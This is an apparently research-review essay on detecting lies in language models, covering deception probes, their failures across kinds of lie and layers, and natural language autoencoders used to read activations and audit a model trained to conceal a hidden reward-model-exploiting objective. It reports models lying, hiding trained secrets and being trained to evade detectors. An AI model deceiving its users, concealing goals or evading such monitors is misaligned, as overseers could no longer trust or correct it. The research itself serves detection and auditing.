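The pair of instructions used to train a probe affects its performance more than any other training choice. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. This suggests that the probes respond to a state that the instruction creates, and hardly at all to the subject of the reply.

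### Familiar lies and unfamiliar ones

Liars' Bench is a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote in seven settings. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B, each on a single dataset. Five of the six datasets came from Liars' Bench, and the sixth consisted of instruction pairs. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on their own datasets and 0.732 on the others, and in 6 of the 30 transfers the AUROC was below 0.5. They also set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. At those thresholds, the best of their six detectors caught 47% of Llama's lies, and a probe trained on instruction pairs caught 32%. Where lies are rare, most of the answers flagged by such a detector would still be honest.

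An AUROC well below 0.5 means that a probe tends to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. This happens when a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, such as one about biological weapons, that it has answered correctly elsewhere. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried five kinds of probe on such denials by Mistral Small, and all scored between 0.12 and 0.19. A probe trained on half of the same dataset, reading the model's activations after a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the other half. So the activations do distinguish these lies from honest answers, but not along the direction that the probes learned from other lies. Reversing a probe's ranking would turn a score of 0.14 into 0.86, but someone who doesn't already know which replies are lies can't know when to reverse it.

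The choice of layer can matter just as much. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained on instruction pairs scored 0.109 on Llama's denials at one layer and 0.936 at a deeper one. Even at the deeper layer, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies when the researchers set its threshold using everyday replies.

Some of these failures seem to come from narrow training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had Gemma 3 models write in styles such as those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. Probes that had been nearly perfect on plain replies did much worse on the styled ones, falling to chance for the largest model. After training on four of the styles, the probes scored about 0.98 on four others. The failure was more persistent when the kind of deception changed. For the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies scored only 0.147 on examples from MASK,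 a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state.

Natarajan and colleagues addressed this variety by matching a probe's training instructions to the kind of deception. Across ten datasets, the standard probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Picking the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they picked the probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they generated examples of 16 known kinds of deception, and the probe designed for each kind beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16.

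There is also evidence that probes can transfer more widely. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on Qwen detected deception in two other families of models, and that one trained only on English lies separated lies from honest replies perfectly in four other languages. The evidence is strongest for transfer between languages. But a lie translated into Russian is still the same kind of lie, so that result is compatible with probes failing to transfer between kinds of lie.

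Lies that come from training, rather than from an instruction, are harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of Qwen to have a habit and deny it. One of them, for example, tailors its answers to a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers compared the standard probe with two other detectors. One is a probe that reads the model's activation as it answers "did you lie?", and the other uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest replies that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. The medians were as follows:

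| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Training isn't the only cause of the decline. When the researchers instructed a model to keep the user's gender secret, without training it to do so, the instruction-pair probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same instructed secrets, so training probably did cause that probe's decline. A separate AI model that read the transcripts, including the reasoning that the models write before they reply, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the hidden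 belief. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four methods were better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models.

### What the probe has learned

A probe with enough parameters can fit labels that have nothing to do with the model. An activation of Gemma 3 27B is a list of 5,376 numbers, and a flat boundary in a space of 5,376 dimensions can separate up to 5,377 points into any two groups, unless the points happen to line up. Kumar's probes had 1,200 training examples, so they could have fitted even random labels perfectly.

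In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising labels. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it did nearly as well with random labels.

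Later work disputes how much the control task shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control task, which makes the task unlike language and easy for a probe that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success with random labels comes entirely from the probe. The method it tests scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other evidence pointed the opposite way.

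The nearest equivalent for deception would be to label each fact "honest" or "deceptive" at random. A probe could memorise those labels but would do no better than guessing on new facts, so testing on new facts already rules out pure memorising. However, a probe can succeed on new cases by tracking a real property that merely accompanies lying. High selectivity is therefore not enough to show that the activations encode deception, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to indicate that they encode the target property.

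One such property is the wording of the reply. Of Llama's 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, 125 are denials of knowledge, so labeling every denial a lie would give an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They also tested 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and 97.5% scored below 0.733. Three directions that contrasted deceptive characters with honest ones scored between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than some random directions. One of the three had performed well on the full dataset, where it flagged 88% of the lies, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials.

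### Readable but unused

Even a probe that passes such controls may detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, an instruction to deceive may change many of the model's activations, including some that don't affect its reply.

Steering can test whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. Al Zami and colleagues gave Llama 27 roles, each with an awkward fact and a reason to hide it. Each answer scored 1 if it disclosed the fact, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it didn't. Steering towards deceptive characters cut the average from 0.48 to 0.20, while steering along two random directions had no such effect. Steering along the direction of a standard probe lowered the average by only 0.09, which could have been chance. Yet that probe separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.971 on another set of Llama's replies. The experiment was small, with a single AI reader judging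 one answer per role. The steered answers also took on the characters' manner of speaking, so the effect may have been partly stylistic.

A detector can catch lies by using a trace that accompanies them, even if the trace plays no part in producing them. But there is less reason to expect such a trace to accompany lies in new situations. Researchers can also train a model to evade a detector, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) demonstrates.

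### When a false statement is a lie

Every hit rate in this section depends on which replies someone labelled as lies. In ordinary usage, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and means to mislead. So whoever labels the replies must judge what the model believes and intends before any detector is tested. Cooney and colleagues drop the requirement of intent and count any false statement that the model believes to be false, but they still need to know what the model believes.

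Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. Their main concern is *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal, as a poker player does by bluffing. They compare this with deception in animals. A stick insect fools predators merely by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet may simply have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably producing a learned response rather than trying to make Alice believe something false.

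Role-play also makes deception harder to label. In one MASK scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention and holding his gaze, as in a novel. MASK would label the reply dishonest, though a novelist who writes such a scene isn't lying. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect prompts like this in real use, and the newer and larger ones mostly called them implausible.

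Smith and colleagues trace these problems to the way people attribute mental states. An observer who knows what an animal wants and sees what it does can often work out what it believes. This is harder with language models because their goals are also uncertain and, in a plain conversation, their statements are their only actions. If a model contradicts itself, the observer has no other behavior to help determine which statement reflects its belief.

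### Labels that leave intention out

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that predicting behaviour without mentioning mental states might be more fruitful, though they would not strictly call the result a deception detector. This matters little to someone who wants an instrument reading, as long as the label makes clear what the reading covers.

One option is to label each reply by the preceding instruction. Such labels are certain, but they can show only that a detector distinguishes replies given under different instructions, not that it detects lies. In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite an instruction to lie. The probe for the 4-billion-parameter model detected these failed lies about as reliably as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998, and the result for the 27-billion-parameter model was similar. The probe evidently responded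 to the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model obeyed it. Kumar notes that this is consistent with an intention to deceive, but also with something simpler, such as recognising the type of prompt.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a reply as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement it otherwise gets right. This excludes failed lies and honest mistakes without any claim about intention. But to show that a detector responds to the lie and not just to the instruction, the test must also include truthful replies under the same instruction. Any label that requires an instruction also leaves out lies told without one, which are the lies users most need to detect.

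Researchers can instead give the model a reason to say something false. Asking the same question with and without this incentive shows how much the model's answers change and whether a detector's score changes with them. But the incentive alone doesn't establish that the model lied. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model told the truth, but the standard probe flagged its reply as deceptive, perhaps because a lie would have suited the role.

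A model may give a wrong answer because of an incentive without trying to mislead the user. In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, the user says that a correct answer will help them make a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal.

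The most informative of these labels compares a reply with the model's answers elsewhere. If a model chooses B under several neutral phrasings of a question but C when the user mentions a harmful purpose, C counts as a lie. Researchers can then test whether a detector picks up departures from the model's usual answer. The label doesn't require an instruction to lie, and it distinguishes these departures from ignorance.

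But a model may contradict itself between two contexts because its beliefs changed. Smith and colleagues used Gemini's system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, to tell it that it was Qwen. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this claim, even though it nearly always dropped the characters it played in MASK when asked to stop role-playing. They conclude that the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

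The supposedly correct answers behind the labels can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check these answers in the Liars' Bench dataset of harmful questions. It disagreed with the answer key for 34% of replies labelled as lies and 13% of replies labelled as honest. If the key is wrong, the model's two answers still contradict each other, but the one labelled a lie may be true. Comparing answers also misses a model that tells the same lie everywhere or misleads by leaving things out.

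A model's use of a fact it denies knowing can also be evidence that it believes that fact. Cooney and colleagues asked their models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form can show whether the speaker is a man or a woman. On tests like this, models with a secret belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases for one version of Qwen and 78% for a newer one. This is better evidence than a bare contradiction, but relying on it is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states is already a way of detecting a lie, so the test set can contain only lies that some method can catch.

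### Standards for belief

If researchers could read beliefs directly from activations, they could compare them with what the model states. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
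- *Coherence*: it treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, and gives the same verdict when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe tracks truth, because researchers can test it only on settled facts, where true statements also share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes more than 80% accurate on simple statements were only 40% to 60% accurate on statements containing "not". Coherence is also too weak on its own, since a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks truth. The standard of use connects a representation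 to the model's behaviour, and a probe's score can't establish that connection without an intervention.

Al Zami and colleagues built a direction that comes closer to measuring what a model knows. They had an AI assistant write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and they followed every question with the same denial of knowledge. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two groups, so building it required no examples of lies. They tested it on false and honest denials with identical wording. It scored 0.793 on Llama, where the upper limit for random directions was 0.733, and 0.840 on Mistral, where the limit was 0.755. It barely passed the limit on Qwen and did not pass it on Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies.

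A detector like this could identify a false denial of knowledge without assuming anything about the model's goal. However, the false and honest denials answered different questions, so topic may explain part of the result. The method is also not uniformly reliable, since a direction built the same way scored 0.440, slightly worse than guessing, on a version of Mistral trained to conceal the user's gender. The researchers have steered models along this direction in only two small trials, so it is still unknown whether the models use it.

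## Written descriptions of a model's internal activity

A probe gives a score for one property, which its builder has to choose in advance. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for would rather have a description of the activation in words, and several tools now generate such descriptions. They are easy to read but harder to check than a score, because a single description may contain a dozen equally fluent claims, some true and some false.

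### Labels for single neurons

The simplest descriptions are labels for neurons. A neuron is a unit that computes one number for each token, and its label should state what makes that number high. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and picked the 20 in which a neuron reached its highest values. GPT-4 read these and wrote a short label. A second instance of GPT-4 then received only the label and some text, and predicted the neuron's value at each token. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values.

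The vast majority of labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 1 in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and a correlation that size explains only about 2% of the variance.

A bad label can still score highly. The research group EleutherAI points out that this kind of scoring favours labels that are too broad. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains the word "stop" ten times, five of them after "don't", and a neuron is active only on those five. The label "the word 'stop'" predicts activity on all ten. Half of those predictions are wrong, but the correlation between predicted and actual activity is still 0.71 because the label is right about the other 990 tokens.

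The score also doesn't show what the neuron does. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that the labels are "simply describing a correlation" and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the same label would fit both. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced a neuron's values with the predicted ones while GPT-2 was running and measured how much the model's output changed. This test took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation score.

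### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label, so researchers often label *features* instead. They find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Each direction is a feature, and researchers label it much as they would a neuron, from the texts in which it is most active.

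In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these labels would score worse if the network had learned nothing. They replaced the trained parameters of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, with random numbers. They then fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained and random versions and had a Llama model label 100 features from each. To score a label, they gave Llama texts with certain tokens marked and had it classify whether the marks matched the label. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random networks overlapped. The curves were further apart in the smallest models.

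The score does still measure something. In another version of the experiment, the researchers fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word never looked the same twice, and label scores fell almost to chance. A random network, by contrast, treats each word consistently. If "serendipitous" always enters as the same list of numbers, it produces a recognisable pattern further on, and a feature can respond to that pattern. The label "the word 'serendipitous'" would then be correct, but it wouldn't show that the network had learned a concept.

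Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract things, whereas those in random networks still responded to only one or a few words. The scores did not reflect this difference. The random network thus serves as a control, as Hewitt and Liang's random labels did for probes. A good score supports the claim that a feature is active on certain texts, but a claim about what a network learned in training needs a comparison with an untrained one.

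### How a natural language autoencoder works

A label describes one feature across many texts. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, describes a whole activation at one token of one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It works like this:

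1. The target model reads a text. The researchers record its activation *h* at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and rescale it to length 1.
2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the target model, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with *h* inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description *z* of four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target model's earlier layers, reads *z* without seeing *h* or the original text. It outputs an estimate *ĥ* of the activation.
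4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the loss, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², which is the squared distance between the activation and the estimate.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones that let the reconstructor get closest to *h*.

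The standard measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where E is an average over many activations and *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect reconstruction. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be from guessing the average. The Claude NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

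The loss accepts any text that the reconstructor can turn back into the activation, even if the text is false or not in English. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each text a language model would use to predict what comes next. For example, one text about the Korean court in 1519 breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's summary notes that the name of the Joseon dynasty has to be completed. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Later training penalizes the verbalizer for straying too far from the style it has learned.

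An NLA starts by imitating Claude's guesses about what a model might be computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt to Claude "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

### Anthropic's checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five prediction tasks with known answers. A grader read only the description and had to work out something about the text or the model's behaviour. For all three Claude models they tried, performance improved on every task as the FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. On a text classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

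These results show that the descriptions carry information and that training adds to it. But the researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. An investigator usually has that text, so the tasks don't show that an investigator would learn anything new from the descriptions.

The two copies might also develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the passages carries information that a human reader would miss. The researchers shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying much on exact wording or order. Shortening the descriptions or removing contradictions from them reduced the FVE much more, but those changes also remove content.

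They also used the reconstructor to test whether a description had picked up something that affects the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends "grab it", and at the end of that line the description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words such as "carrot". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ. Then they steered the model at that token:

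*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

With α at 0.5 or above, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Adding a direction made from the word "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Claude with the difference between the original and edited versions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with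 a random direction, although they had not added any mention of odd numbers. But Claude's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what Claude believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*: the direction carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The result shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one answer. The experiments are also better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn edited words into a direction with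 a matching effect, but it might do the same with words that had no basis in Claude's internal activity.

### False details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. One description, for example, wrongly describes a text about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text. Claims about the text's theme were true more often than claims about specifics. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (2026), Michael Zhang and Alex Turner report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details.

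Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this tendency is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

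All these figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Users of an NLA mostly want to know about the model's internal state, such as whether it suspects it is being tested, and those claims can't be checked against a known answer. A tool with a known error rate on the text might have a similar one on the state, but nobody has shown this. The two kinds of claim differ because Claude could read the text when it wrote the warm-start summaries but could only guess at the state.

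### An NLA trained on falsehoods

Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA's descriptions depend on those summaries. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's released code, and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the mildest version, every summary ended with a sentence from the Roman senator Cato: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this to its descriptions, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of roughly 780 steps of reinforcement learning. In the next version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. The loss should produce roughly this result, because descriptions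 have a length limit and words that are the same for every activation use up space without helping the reconstructor.

In the most important version, Claude had to make false statements about each text. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training, Zhang and Turner had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim about 1,000 new texts from 0 to 1 for how true it was of its text. They call a true claim "plausible" because it may still not describe what the model was computing.

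| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's own summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that was first trained on falsehoods nearly matched the normal NLA at reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims very slightly truer but made the normal NLA's less true. Training removed words that didn't help the reconstructor but left false statements in place if they were informative.

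Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false descriptions can work so well. First, the reconstructor may rely mostly on a few true words. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the passage about the last token matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. An NLA that started from summaries containing only that passage reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If texts about one subject tend to produce one kind of falsehood, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood.

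If the numerals on a digital thermometer were swapped, so that it showed 7 for 2, 4 for 9 and so on, its display would still vary perfectly with the temperature, and anyone with the list of swaps could read it. The reconstructor learns the equivalent of such a list during training, but a human reading the description has only the ordinary meanings of the words.

The test used only one small, rather old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own run. Even its normal NLA made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so a better-trained NLA might give better results. But the Opus NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than both of Zhang and Turner's, which supports their main point that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an NLA's claims are true.

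### Identifying an activation and describing it

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims were contradicted or unsupported by the text. They also trained three NLAs and found that false claims and bad writing increased as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the trend may depend on the model or the training. Neither group found the decline in false claims that one might expect from better reconstruction.

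Yet the same descriptions were informative. From a description alone, another language model could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used pairs of near-identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who lent the book. Before reinforcement learning, the correct answer was 2 to 3 times as probable given the right description as given the description of the other text. Early in that training, it was 3 to 11 times as probable. The descriptions therefore conveyed more than the general topic.

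One of their examples suggests how a false claim can be informative. The text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives several other names instead, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both are wrong, but their surnames share letters with "Grizzell", which a reconstructor could probably use.

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. At a party, "the man drinking a martini" can pick out the right guest even if his glass contains water. Reconstruction rewards a description for picking out the right activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example from Chalnev, who independently invented a very similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev concluded that the round trip from activation to text and back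 was working, not that the descriptions were good.

A more direct test is to reverse one claim at a time and see how much worse the reconstruction gets. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses this test and describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim. So a claim may be false even if reversing it makes the reconstruction worse.

Changing the reward can help. Lek and colleagues replaced the single estimate *ĥ* with a model of all the activations that a description might fit, and rewarded descriptions for narrowing that range. For Gemma 3 12B, this cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, with little change in how useful the descriptions were. Most claims were still unreliable, and the new reward, like the old one, doesn't check them against the text.

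### Does a description add anything to the text?

A true description may still be useless if it only repeats what the model has just read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with two older methods. Privileged information is what an observer could learn from the model's activations but not from its inputs and outputs. In Patchscopes, researchers insert an activation into a language model, with no extra training, and prompt the model to complete a sentence about the activation. In LIT, they first train the describing model to answer questions about activations.

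A common benchmark for these methods tests facts such as the currency of a country. The target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the describing model must answer "dollar" from the activations. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw the text but not the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this model averaged 64%, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 38%. With a Mistral model, it averaged 68%, higher than both. A describing model can therefore pass the benchmark by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. To show that this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild texts from activations. Answers based on the rebuilt texts were about as good as LIT's on most of the tasks.

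A fairer test needs a target trained on information that the describing model hasn't seen. Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained the target on their biographies. When the people and their attributes were entirely made up, both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. When the researchers instead used realistic names with attributes that didn't fit the usual associations, the describing model's answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. The researchers also reversed the arrangement, so that only the describing model had learned about the invented people. LIT still gave the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

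This last result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to read a model's state, because the answers described the wrong model. The 0% scores are harder to interpret, since the target may have learned the facts without representing them in the activations the researchers used. They later fitted simple probes to look for such facts, and these did no better overall than LIT.

Other tests have been more encouraging. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), Karvonen and colleagues found that *activation oracles*, models trained to answer questions about activations, can recover facts that a target model learned in training and that appear nowhere in the text. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that these oracles still make things up, and that they are hard to evaluate because they can recover the text.

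For NLAs, the best evidence comes from comparing two versions of one model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that other researchers had trained to know a secret word and avoid revealing it. They subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The NLA named the secret word for most of the models. Since the subtraction should largely cancel what both models took from the text, the NLA probably got the word from what training had added.

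### Finding a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help with a whole investigation. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Its training included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases of these models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. An auditor succeeded by discovering that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models.

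The auditor was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working with different sets of tools. Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, some of which mentioned known biases of reward models. The researchers had trained the NLA only on general text that never mentioned the fictional study.

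However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the fictional study before it received any activation. As in Li and colleagues' experiments, it could have been drawing on what it had already learned. That may not matter to an auditor, since the information came from the target. But the output would then be closer to a copy's report of what it had learned than to a reading of the target's activation. There is some evidence that the activation mattered. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which would be surprising if the verbalizer were only repeating what it had learned.

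The benefit also depended on the task. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. When auditors could search the documents that had planted the objective, they did well without an NLA. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a different test, in which an AI model reads a transcript and predicts how the target model would behave if something in the transcript changed. The predictor could consult an NLA up to five times, with up to 32 tokens each time. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that NLAs and similar tools added nothing to what the predictor could learn from the target's written reasoning.

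An NLA with a higher FVE is not always more useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests based on auditing, such as whether an NLA reveals that a hint misled the model or that the model made something up without saying so. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them.

An accurate description could tell an auditor nothing beyond the transcript, and a mostly false one could still contain the one lead that matters. Comparing auditors with and without an NLA measures what the descriptions add to everything else the auditor can find out, which the five prediction tasks did not measure. The comparison doesn't show how far to believe any particular claim. Anthropic could tell which audits succeeded because it knew the planted objective. If each audit had a 13% chance of success and the attempts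 were independent, at least one of five would succeed about half the time, but on an ordinary model nobody would know which of the five reports to believe. An audit that found nothing would be very weak evidence that the model had no hidden objective.

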